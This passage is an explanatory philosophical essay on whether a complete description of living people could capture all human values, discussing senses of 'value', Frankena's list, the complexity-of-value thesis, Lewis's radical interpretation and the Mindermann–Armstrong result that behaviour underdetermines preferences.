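# Can a Description of Humanity Today Capture All Human Values?

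## What would it mean to capture human values in a description?

Human values, in the broadest sense, are the things people care about: health, friendship, fairness, beauty, reputation and much else. Philosophers have listed them since Plato. Economists use purchases to estimate how much of one good people will give up for another, and psychologists use questionnaires. If someone combined all this work and went much further, trying to record everything that people alive today value, it is unclear whether the record could be complete or how anyone could tell.

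Philosophers have long asked this question in value theory, the branch of ethics that deals with what is good. Consequentialists hold that one ought to bring about the best outcome, but as the philosopher Thomas Hurka points out in *Value theory* (2014), nobody can do that without knowing what makes outcomes good. Most rival theories include some duty to do good, so people who follow them need to know this too. Economists who measure welfare also face a version of the problem, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Classical economics equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her preferences. Economists of "human development", such as Amartya Sen, look at what she is able to do and be, so they have to decide which abilities count.

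Gabriel's main concern is machines. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they "really desire". Proposals to give AI systems a goal have faced this difficulty ever since. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Literature Review*, compared what 22 authors on AI safety had written about human values by early 2019 and found theories that contradict one another. In some theories, values are real but hidden inside the brain, while in others they exist only in what people do. Some of this disagreement comes from the word "value".

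### Four senses of "value"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used drug addicts to explain what it is to have a free will, and a smoker will serve here. Take a woman who smokes a packet a day, craves cigarettes and wishes she did not crave them. What belongs in a record of her values depends on what one means by the word:

1. What she chooses. She buys cigarettes every day, so the entry is "cigarettes", and the price she pays even gives a rough idea of how much they are worth to her. Economists call this revealed preference.
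2. What moves her. The entry is now a tangle: the craving, the relief of the first cigarette, the fear of illness, the wish to be rid of the habit. Each has some strength, and the craving usually wins.
3. What she would endorse on reflection. The entry is "not smoking", or perhaps "not wanting to smoke".
4. What is in fact worth caring about. Her health, presumably. Perhaps the pleasure of smoking as well, if pleasure is good wherever it occurs. Her own opinion does not settle it.

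Frankfurt's vocabulary, set out in Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, helps distinguish what moves the smoker from what she endorses. Her craving is a first-order desire, a desire to do something. Her wish to be without the craving is a second-order desire, since its object is another desire. If she also wants the desire to abstain to govern her conduct, she has a second-order volition. She might say she wants this only because she thinks it sounds respectable, which is one reason why asking people is not enough. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* compares this unwilling addict with Frankfurt's wanton addict, who has the same dependence but no view about which of her desires should win. Both take the drug, so the difference between them would appear in a record of what they endorse but not in a record of their choices.

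What people endorse after reflection may still differ from what is worth caring about. Suppose the smoker goes through all the medical evidence, thinks hard, and decides she would rather smoke, so that smoking is now something she endorses. Gabriel gives a stranger example, a person who resolves to spend life counting the blades of grass in a field, giving up health and friends to do it. On David Hume's view, someone with full information and good reasoning could have any aim, including this one. Kant and Derek Parfit thought that aims themselves can be rational or irrational, but there is little agreement about which aims are rational.

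The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports a more general argument that G. E. Moore made in 1903. Moore rejected the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire" because one can always sensibly ask whether something we desire to desire is good. If the two phrases meant the same thing, he argued, the question would make no sense. Philosophers still dispute how much this proves, and some deny that there are any facts about what is good.

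Gabriel thinks the practical implications are smaller than they seem, because we could only align a machine with a set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. Likewise, a description of humanity can only contain people's beliefs about what is good, including any mistaken ones.

Writers on the subject switch between these senses, often without saying so. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgment that one option is better. These are roughly the first three senses above. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition of values too vague to work with and uses one drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor instead. On that definition, values are the criteria a person chooses by, excluding any she holds merely as a means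 to something else. The smoker's entry would then be a criterion, perhaps "being in charge of myself", rather than cigarettes or abstinence.

Few people who want to record human values would settle for recording choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those that people have scaled back to fit their circumstances. In Sen's example, a person who has had little opportunity and little hope may therefore put up with deprivation more easily than someone luckier would.

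### Snapshots, encodings and completeness

A snapshot here means a description of humanity at one date. It covers people's brains, behaviour, writings and institutions, in as much detail as one likes. It includes the smoker's purchases, her diary and the state of her neurons, but none of these is labelled as a value. Someone has to turn the snapshot into an encoding of what people value, and the encoding can take three forms.

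The simplest is an inventory, a list of values. A formula with weights goes further. In its plainest version it is a sum:

$$U(x) = w_1 a_1(x) + w_2 a_2(x) + \dots + w_n a_n(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible state of the world, each attribute $a_i(x)$ measures how much of one valued thing that state contains, and $w_i$ is the weight on it. The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is an exchange rate, the number of units of the second value worth giving up for one unit of the first. This sum is surely too crude, since it keeps the exchange rate between freedom and comfort the same whether people have plenty of freedom or almost none. More elaborate formulas let the rate vary, but they still have to specify it for every combination of amounts.

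The remaining form is a pointer, an instruction for finding out what people value. "Give this woman what she would want after a month without nicotine" is a pointer that mentions neither health nor pleasure. Many pointers rely on extrapolation, which means working out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. We can apply a pointer to living people, in which case the answer may change as they do, or to a snapshot, which contains no evidence from after its date. Either way, the pointer's author has to make choices. Gabriel observes that anyone who has a machine learn values from data must first decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical.

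"Complete" is also ambiguous. At a minimum, a complete encoding might name every value. It might also fix every trade-off, including how much pleasure the smoker should give up for a year of life. Most ambitiously, it might settle every unfamiliar case. Suppose a pill would leave the smoker's craving alone but remove her wish to be free of it, so that she would be at peace with her habit. An inventory that lists "health", "pleasure" and "self-command" could include everything she cares about and still not determine whether she should take the pill.

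A description of human values perhaps should not try to settle every trade-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security and no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, and may not regard them as equally good. If so, an accurate description of her values would leave that trade-off unsettled, and a formula that settled it would include a weighting she does not have.

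Replacing the formula with a list of every comparison people would make between whole possible histories of the world does not help either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a list would take up an enormous amount of space and give little or no guidance in a new situation.

An encoding can go wrong by omission, leaving out a value, or by false inclusion, recording as a value something that is not one, such as a habit, a bias or a mistake. For anyone who wants to know what the smoker endorses, a list of values based on her purchases falsely includes "cigarettes" and omits "not smoking". For a market researcher, the same list contains no error. Omission also occurs with Sen's deprived person, who has stopped asking for things she would value, so they leave little trace in what she says or does.

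### Frankena's list

The best-known inventory in this literature is in *Ethics* (1973), a textbook by the American philosopher William Frankena. It has eighteen lines of things that might be good in themselves, rather than for what they lead to. They include life, health, strength, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, aesthetic experience, virtue, friendship and a just distribution of goods and evils. They also include power, adventure and a good reputation, which a moralist might have left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this one of the most comprehensive lists anyone has suggested, and says that almost every philosopher who has addressed what is good in itself will find an answer somewhere on it.

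Frankena offered the list as a set of candidates. He explained that philosophers such as Plato, Moore and W. D. Ross go through some or all of these items and ask which ones it is rational to desire for their own sakes. Their resulting lists are shorter: Ross kept virtue and knowledge but dropped beauty, and Henry Sidgwick kept only pleasure. Later writers present the items differently. *William Frankena's list of terminal values*, an entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, describes them as things "valued in themselves", and other writing on AI describes them as things that many cultures and people seem to value. This treats proposals about what is worth wanting as a finding about what people want. The claim about cultures may well be true, but it needs separate evidence, because Frankena's text cites no survey.

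Frankena acknowledged some of the list's gaps. He wrote that its items overlap and that others could be added. He didn't list religious goods separately because they presuppose that God exists, and he suggested that love and knowledge of God would come under the entries for love and knowledge. Another conspicuous omission, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the value many people now find in wilderness or in the survival of an animal species, apart from any use to humans. Frankena could reply that existing entries, such as beauty, cover this too. But "beauty" poorly describes what someone cares about when they want an ugly, unvisited swamp left alone, and if entries can be stretched that far, it is hard to say what would count as an omission. The list also covers only goods. A matching list of evils would have to include pain, and probably cruelty and humiliation.

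Several entries may not belong on the list. Frankena himself thought that knowing a truth is good in itself but the truth alone is not, since there may be truths that nobody knows. He said the same of beauty and just distribution, and would keep them on the list only if it was understood that the good lies in experiencing them. Many people would disagree about justice, and would want a fair distribution even if nobody contemplated its fairness. The entry on pleasure covers pleasures "of all or certain kinds", which leaves open whether it includes enjoying another person's suffering. Frankena thought such enjoyment was good as pleasure but bad overall, a judgment that depends on how much weight each value gets, which the list doesn't specify.

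### The complexity-of-value thesis

In AI safety, people usually cite Frankena's list to support the complexity-of-value thesis. *Complexity of value*, a reference entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, states that if an AI had to do the right things "without further looking at humans", taking no advice after its makers finished it, its goal would have to contain a large amount of information. People often leave out the condition that the AI can't look at humans again. The amount of information is measured by algorithmic, or Kolmogorov, complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing.

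The condition matters because it exempts instructions that point to human values without describing them. Yudkowsky's short version says there is no simple and "non-meta" solution. A reader of Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the same text on another site, asked what "non-meta" excluded. The author named systems that query people when the data are ambiguous, systems that model what people want, and "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. A short instruction of that kind does not contradict the thesis.

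The full statement also restricts how one may find the short goal. The thesis is true if no practicable and morally acceptable method of building AI offers a reliably knowable way to write the system's goal briefly and still achieve enough of the possible value. This restriction excludes a very small program that might, in principle, rerun evolution until it found a species like ours and then read off what that species values. Such a program would need an impracticable amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking beings.

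Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three claims. The first is that value consists of many independent facts, and the second is that no clever principle compresses them. The third, fragility of value, is that a machine that pursues a slightly wrong description hard can lose most of what is valuable. To illustrate the first claim, he imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. It proposes a universe full of tiny programs receiving high rewards. After one correction it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the earlier answers did not imply.

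Yudkowsky supports incompressibility with a counting argument. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, but only about $2^{7920}$ descriptions of 990 bytes or fewer, and each description can stand for at most one string. So no more than about one string in $2^{80}$ can be shortened by ten bytes or more. Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than one in 1,024, is true but far too cautious. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values were produced by evolution and culture. Something can also look patternless and still have a short description, as the digits of pi do, since a short program prints them. Yudkowsky grants that he has no general demonstration that every simple proposal must fail, and that a definite proof would require settling what makes anything good.

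Frankena is an odd source to cite for the thesis, since he concluded that nearly everything on his own list is good because of one or both of two features, some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence. This probably isn't the sort of compression Yudkowsky rules out, though it sounds like it. Frankena held that satisfactions differ in kind and have no common measure, and that excellence means meeting whatever standard suits the activity, be it gymnastics, history or painting. Writing out those standards would restore most of the length that his summary removed.

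A commenter on Arbital doubted that length was the right thing to worry about. The commenter argued that even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, nobody should irrevocably commit a machine to one concrete specification of that goal in the near future. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that having only a few values to list would not by itself make a description safe to act on. The thesis rules out brief encodings that a machine must use without consulting anyone again, but it allows very long ones, and a snapshot of humanity would hold far more than 1,000 bytes. The difficulty with a snapshot is working out which of those bytes are about values.

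## Does a complete account of people's brains and behaviour settle what they value?

There is a short argument that a complete description of people today must contain their values. If two worlds matched in every fact about people, down to the last neuron, purchase and diary entry, it is hard to see how people in one could value friendship while their counterparts in the other did not, because nothing would explain the difference. If that is right, the facts about people fix what they value, and a full enough description leaves no value out. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that there can be no difference in people's values without some difference in the facts about them.

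Supervenience alone is not enough to compile an inventory of people's values. Let $D$ be the complete description and $V$ be what people value. Supervenience means that $V = f(D)$ for some function $f$, but it doesn't specify which one. One function of $D$ lists whatever the smoker buys as what she values, and another lists the opposite of whatever she buys. The number of commas in her diary is also a function of $D$. Two worlds with the same description can't differ in any of these. Someone could therefore accept the argument, have the complete description, and still be unable to say whether the smoker values cigarettes.

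### Lewis's Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1974) asks readers to imagine knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind. They know how he moves, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how all these facts depend on one another. From this they have to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

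Lewis wanted to know how, and how far, the physical facts determine the mental ones. He brought in an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise that question, not to propose a method for finding out about people. He presupposed supervenience, the view that there cannot be two Karls who are exactly alike physically but differ in what they believe, desire or mean. He called this "a sort of minimal materialism", partly because the physical facts might determine the mental ones even if nobody could state them in the language of physics.

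As Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Donald Davidson, who named the project in 1973, allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, and programmes of that kind have gradually fallen out of favour. A snapshot that includes brains is closer to what Lewis had in mind.

Even with all the physical facts, Lewis needs extra principles to work out Karl's desires, and he takes them from common sense about people. He lists six, of which Rationalization and Charity matter most for desires. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, the interpreter should credit him with beliefs and desires that would make raising it a good idea. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that, by the interpreter's own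 lights, he ought to have. Lewis expected the complaint that this is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" In his refined version, a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The match is only rough because upbringing can also change basic values, for example by teaching Karl to like raw eel.

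The remaining principles are about language. According to them, Karl mostly tries to speak the truth, and mostly believes what he could be brought to say. The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, and his attitudes are the same whichever language we report them in. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, counting speech as one more kind of behaviour. Only then would he use these principles to work out what Karl's words mean. So the interpreter initially treats Karl's answer to a survey about his values as just a noise he makes, to be explained along with the rest of his behaviour.

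The principle of charity is a problem for anyone trying to record every human value. Suppose Karl fasts for a week every spring, and the interpreter sees no value in fasting. If she follows the principle, she will lean towards concluding that Karl has a mistaken belief about his health rather than that he values the fast itself. A compiler is already most likely to omit unusual values, and the principle makes omitting them seem like good method.

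### More than one interpretation

Even with such principles, several interpretations may fit. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist can make either translation fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the translation of other words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe. Davidson also accepted some indeterminacy, but compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where the numbers differ but anyone who knows the conversion can see that they describe the same temperature.

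Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean. He also conceded that when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, and he gave "the confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible example. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ about beliefs or desires. If anyone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved that some principle was missing. He rightly called this a credo, since no example could count against it. His concession about compromises matters more here, because the smoker is in much the same position as the thief, as is nearly everyone on some subject. Where people's desires are confused, Lewis's own principles may leave several acceptable answers.

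### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Economists and computer scientists work on a version of Karl's problem with real data. They infer people's preferences from their choices, assuming that people choose to maximise some expected reward. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest published application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But even if people are perfectly rational, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

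Some of that ambiguity is harmless, like the choice of temperature scale, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to all of them changes no preference. Watching rational people in enough different environments removes much of the rest. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), ask what ambiguity remains when people do not reliably choose what is best by their own standards.

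They begin with a person's policy, written $\pi$, which gives the action she would take in every possible situation. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching her for longer. They then suppose that two hidden things produce it. One is a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation and stands for what she wants. The other is a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, irrationality and bias. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if

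$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and has to find the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives meets the condition.

A policy is like a ciphertext made by adding a secret random key, used only once, to a message. The planner is the key, and the person's values are the message. The ciphertext is compatible with every possible message of that length, because for each message some key would have produced it. Collecting the ciphertext more carefully doesn't help.

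Suppose a woman called Ruth chooses between fruit and cake three times a day. She has fruit at breakfast, and cake at tea and after dinner. At least four pairs fit:

| Reading | Reward function | Planner | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves what she eats | 1 for fruit at breakfast and for cake later, 0 otherwise | She takes the option with the highest reward | Bring her cake at tea |
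| She is weak-willed about her health | 1 for fruit and 0 for cake, at every meal | She takes the highest reward at breakfast and the sweetest thing later | Hide the cake |
| She wants the opposite of what she does | −1 for fruit at breakfast and for cake later, 0 otherwise | She takes the option with the lowest reward | Bring cake at breakfast and fruit later |
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | She has fruit at breakfast and cake later, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |

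All four readings predict every meal correctly. We can't decide between them by asking Ruth, because what she says is also part of her policy. If she says she wishes she ate less cake, someone who holds the third reading will reply that she also says whatever she least wants to say.

Except for the weak-willed reading, these are the pairs that Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate. Applied to Ruth's whole life, "She loves what she does" counts everything she ever does as a value, including her typing errors and missed trains, while "She wants nothing" leaves out every value she has. The complete record of her behaviour therefore fits both an inventory with the most false inclusions possible and one with the most omissions possible.

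The choice between readings matters a great deal to anyone who acts on one. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about a helper's regret, which is the gap between the best possible outcome and the one the helper achieves. Whatever the helper does, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This follows from pairing any reward function with its negative. Whatever the helper gains on one it loses on the other, so its two regrets add up to the full distance between the best and worst outcomes, and at least one of them must be half of that or more.

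### Does simplicity pick out the right split?

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong writes that he initially thought this preference might help here too. He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the same program-length measure that Yudkowsky uses.

Their argument has two steps. Given any compatible pair, a very short program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a very short program can also write down each degenerate pair. To get the pair on which Ruth loves what she does, for example, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy recommends and adds an instruction to take the highest reward. Putting the steps together, for every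 compatible pair $(p, R)$,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is complexity and $c$ is a constant. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair could be.

The obvious objection is that the constant's size depends on the programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong admit that someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair has the one-character code "0" and every other pair is extremely long. In ordinary languages, though, the extra steps are things like a loop that finds the largest of several numbers, which takes a few lines of code and is negligible next to a program that reproduces everything a person would ever do.

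But a few lines can still determine which pair simplicity favours. The usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a theory's prior probability for each extra bit of length, so a theory 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. Suppose the shortest way to generate Ruth's behaviour is to simulate a woman who cares about her health and has weak willpower after noon. Then the shortest program for a degenerate pair would contain that simulation plus some code to disguise it, and a strict preference for simplicity would reject the degenerate pair. The inequality above allows for this, so to show that simplicity fails, one also has to show that the sensible pair is longer than its degenerate rivals.

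Mindermann and Armstrong also argue for this, and label the claim a conjecture. They point out that a "reasonable" pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, contains a great deal of detail. For example, it has to capture how strongly anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to shift what people will pay, affects each person for each product, including why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that much of this detail is not in the behaviour, because it depends on who is judging. American and Indian observers explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even people's judgments of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Finally, thinkers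 have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

The amount of detail proves little, because Ruth's behaviour also takes a very long program to generate and what matters is which program is longer. The history of failed searches is weak evidence, as Mindermann and Armstrong partly concede. The variation between judges is better evidence. If it takes a hundred independent yes-or-no judgments to arrive at a reasonable pair, and Ruth's behaviour settles none of them, the pair needs about a hundred bits more than the behaviour does. But if judges disagree this much, many pairs would also be acceptable to some sensible judge. Simplicity would succeed if any one of those pairs were the shortest, so "conjecture" seems the right word.

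Even if the conjecture is false, another problem remains. Reversing the sign of both parts of any pair gives a person who wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. The behaviour stays the same, and the program gets longer by roughly two minus signs. The reversed version of weak-willed Ruth wants to eat badly, acts against that desire at breakfast, and gets what she wants later in the day only because she grabs the sweetest thing in reach.

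Both versions of Ruth give the same predictions, but someone recording her values wants the reward function itself, which has the wrong sign in one version. A physicist might reply that nobody worries about inserting two cancelling minus signs into a law of nature, but people mostly use the law for its predictions, which stay the same.

A strict preference for shortness would still favour the account without the minus signs. But it isn't clear why the shortest account of someone's behaviour should be the truth about what he wants. Suppose a son says he loves his mother and telephones her twice a year, each time after his sister reminds him. "He wants to avoid feeling guilty" is a shorter explanation than "he loves her, but he is shy, works long hours and has a bad memory." The shorter explanation may be false, and anyone who relies on it to conclude that he doesn't love her is assuming something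 about what love requires.

### Looking inside the brain

The theorem is about behaviour, but a snapshot also contains brains, which can reveal more than a person's policy. In his informal version, Armstrong lets the observer examine a person's internal wiring too, but says the observer can learn only her policy from it. Yet an engineer with the wiring diagrams can distinguish a machine that looks up its answers in a table from one that compares its options, even if the two behave identically. Similarly, if Ruth's brain represents several foods and compares them before she reaches for one, "she wants nothing" is a poor description of how she works, even if it fits everything she does.

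An appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's own paper gives an example in which reading someone's decision procedure helps identify what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think Bob's hand is weak, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his hand is strong. The call fits both explanations, but her decision procedure could distinguish them. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants Bob to win. But this works only if the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain in this way.

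Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that most theories of mental content use to explain what a brain state represents. Information principles base this on what the state correlates with, so a neuron represents edges if it fires when edges are in view. Use principles base it on what the state causes. One classic use principle is that someone desires a thing, roughly, when she acts in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither kind gives a complete theory. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave several answers open.

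By that use principle, Ruth desires cake at tea, since she acts in ways that get her cake. This plausibly explains what moves her, but not whether she is being weak-willed, because a weak-willed person also acts to get the cake. Similarly, by applying a good enough theory of the brain to a good enough scan, we might detect both the smoker's craving and her wish to be rid of it, and measure the strength of each. Both would be real states of her brain, so whether an inventory of values should include one or both depends on which sense of "value" the compiler has in mind.

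Chalmers also raises a difficulty about completeness. He proposes a "thought log" for AI systems that would list all of a system's beliefs and goals. But someone who believes one claim arguably also believes that either that claim or another is true, whatever the other claim is. The full list would be infinite, so whoever keeps the log has to restrict it, perhaps to the thoughts that are currently active or to the most significant ones. An inventory of values drawn directly from brains would need a similar restriction, and choosing the "most significant" thoughts already sounds like a judgment about value.

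Armstrong describes a simple agent whose program is fully known but doesn't settle what the agent values. The whole program is to keep pressing one of two buttons, starting with the first, and to change buttons whenever an outside observer presses a switch. The switch might be like coercive brain surgery that makes the agent act against its true preference for the first button. It might be like a release from annoying social obligations that lets the agent press the second button, which it always preferred. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. These interpretations imply different reward functions, but all of them are consistent with the program.

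A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the example has too little detail. The commenter argued that with a real human, one could find out whether the switch reduced her evolutionary fitness and, if it did, conclude that it had damaged her. This test would separate some of the stories. But it assumes that a person's values follow her biological fitness, so it would classify a woman who uses contraception because she wants no children as damaged. Mindermann and Armstrong say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

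### What human readers bring with them

People constantly infer what others think and want, and they mostly agree. Almost anyone who watched Ruth for a month would reject the idea that she secretly hates everything she does. If humans can make these inferences, the information needed to tell what someone values seems to be available after all.

Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people infer what others value, but argue that they must do so using shared assumptions they did not learn from observation, because behaviour alone cannot support such judgments. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Like the mechanics of walking, these assumptions are hard to notice because people use them without effort. Things people find effortless can be very difficult to program, a pattern roboticists call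 Moravec's paradox.

People disagree about how many assumptions are needed. Another commenter on Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in the kitchen. He could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself, and he made a sandwich. The reading on which he wants the opposite of what he does implies that he wanted to stab himself. He argued that this reading could surely be rejected, and that a large set of similar cases should rule out most of the other absurd ones. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reading is easy, since it takes at most one bit of information, but that the problem is how many readings remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that anyone who added enough cases to exclude them all would have specified the person's values by hand.

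The commenter is right that a few modest assumptions rule out the readings that make the theorem sound absurd. But the knife case works only because everyone already knows that the man didn't want to stab himself, and nobody worked that out from his behaviour alone. It is also an easy case. Sensible people disagree about Ruth's cake and the son's telephone calls, and more observations of behaviour will not settle those disagreements.

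Even taking the normative assumptions from the snapshot requires a normative assumption. A complete description of humanity includes people's ability to infer what others think and want, because that ability is in their brains. A compiler could therefore use a pointer such as "record as Ruth's values whatever the people in the snapshot would say she values". This may well be a good instruction, but it assumes that those people's judgments are correct. It also needs a further rule for cases in which the answer depends on who is asked or how the question is worded.

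Another approach is to assume that people are irrational in a specific, well-studied way, and to infer their preferences from their behaviour on that assumption. Psychologists have found that people tend to discount the future hyperbolically. Roughly, they give extra weight to the immediate present, so Ruth may prefer fruit for next Tuesday but cake when Tuesday comes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people like this generally doesn't reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best policy for them. Hyperbolic discounting is also only one bias, and a simple one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the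 main questions of cognitive science, behavioural psychology and several other fields.

Mindermann and Armstrong present their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is only partly right. Ruth's craving for cake is a fact about her, and finding it requires a good theory of the brain, which is an ordinary scientific premise even if nobody has it yet. Calling her cake-eating a mistake is a different kind of claim, because it means she falls short of some standard, and someone has to choose that standard, even if they simply choose Ruth's own. With a finished science of the mind, we could probably record much of what moves people, but to record what they would endorse on reflection, we would still need a premise about which kinds of reflection count.

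### History, surroundings and the realist's objection

One objection to the argument from matching worlds is that a description of people at a single date leaves out things their values depend on. Suppose a woman treasures the ring her grandmother wore. In another world, exactly like hers today, a thief swapped the ring for a perfect copy years ago, and every trace of the theft has since disappeared. The two women have identical brains and behave in the same way. Yet only the first still has the ring she values, and no description of either world today could show whether the woman in it has the original.

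The teleological theories of mental content that Chalmers lists go further. They hold that what a brain state represents depends on what it correlated with while the species was evolving or the individual was learning. If so, the past partly determines what people's desires are about. Davidson's own views led him to accept that a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, assembled by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no thoughts, because it would have no history of dealing with the things its thoughts were supposed to be about.

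Lewis's original problem already allows for history, since Karl's interpreter knows his physical past. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) did admit that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if one could interpret Karl without considering others of his kind. A snapshot of all humanity meets that worry better than a scan of one person would. Describing the past as well as the present would also meet the worry about history, and the argument from matching worlds would still work. In practice, omitting the past probably loses little, because the snapshot includes memories, letters and archives, and few people's values depend on events that left no trace.

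The realist's objection is harder to answer by adding more facts about people. A realist about value thinks that some things are worth caring about regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Suppose that fish suffer when they suffocate on the deck of a boat, that this is bad, and that nobody alive believes either of these things. A perfect description of humanity would then include people's mistaken beliefs about fish, but not the fact that the fish suffer or that their suffering is bad.

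Most realists accept a wider form of supervenience, on which two worlds that match in every natural respect, fish included, cannot differ in what is good. A compiler could add the fish to the description, which would then record their nerves and movements and perhaps provide good evidence that they suffer. She would still need another source for the principle that suffering is bad wherever it occurs. The fish are therefore an objection to the hope that a complete enough study of people would also show whether people are right. They don't affect a project that records only what people value, in any of the senses that depend on their attitudes.

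## Which values would a snapshot miss, and could extrapolation recover them?

If nobody alive feels a particular concern for fish, a list of what moves people today can leave it out and still be complete. Missing values are a problem for someone who wants to know what people would endorse on reflection or what is in fact worth caring about, or who wants a record that will still describe people in fifty years.

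At least 17,000 years ago, people went deep into the Lascaux cave in south-western France to paint bulls and horses on its walls, so the paintings presumably mattered to them. A snapshot of the present contains the paintings and several theories about them, but not what the painters cared about. Some living cultures are nearly as hard to record. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, number between a few dozen and a few hundred and usually drive visitors away. A perfect snapshot would include their brains, but any snapshot that someone could actually make would contain little about them beyond notes and footage from a few brief encounters.

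Values that nobody has recognised yet are harder to discuss, because anyone who could give an example would already have recognised it.

### Two arguments that every society is missing something

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, avoids this difficulty by arguing that modern Western societies are probably doing something terrible, without saying what it is. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

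Williams's first argument is historical. Almost every past society oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought needless wars, and routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He doubts that his generation is so special, and suggests that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

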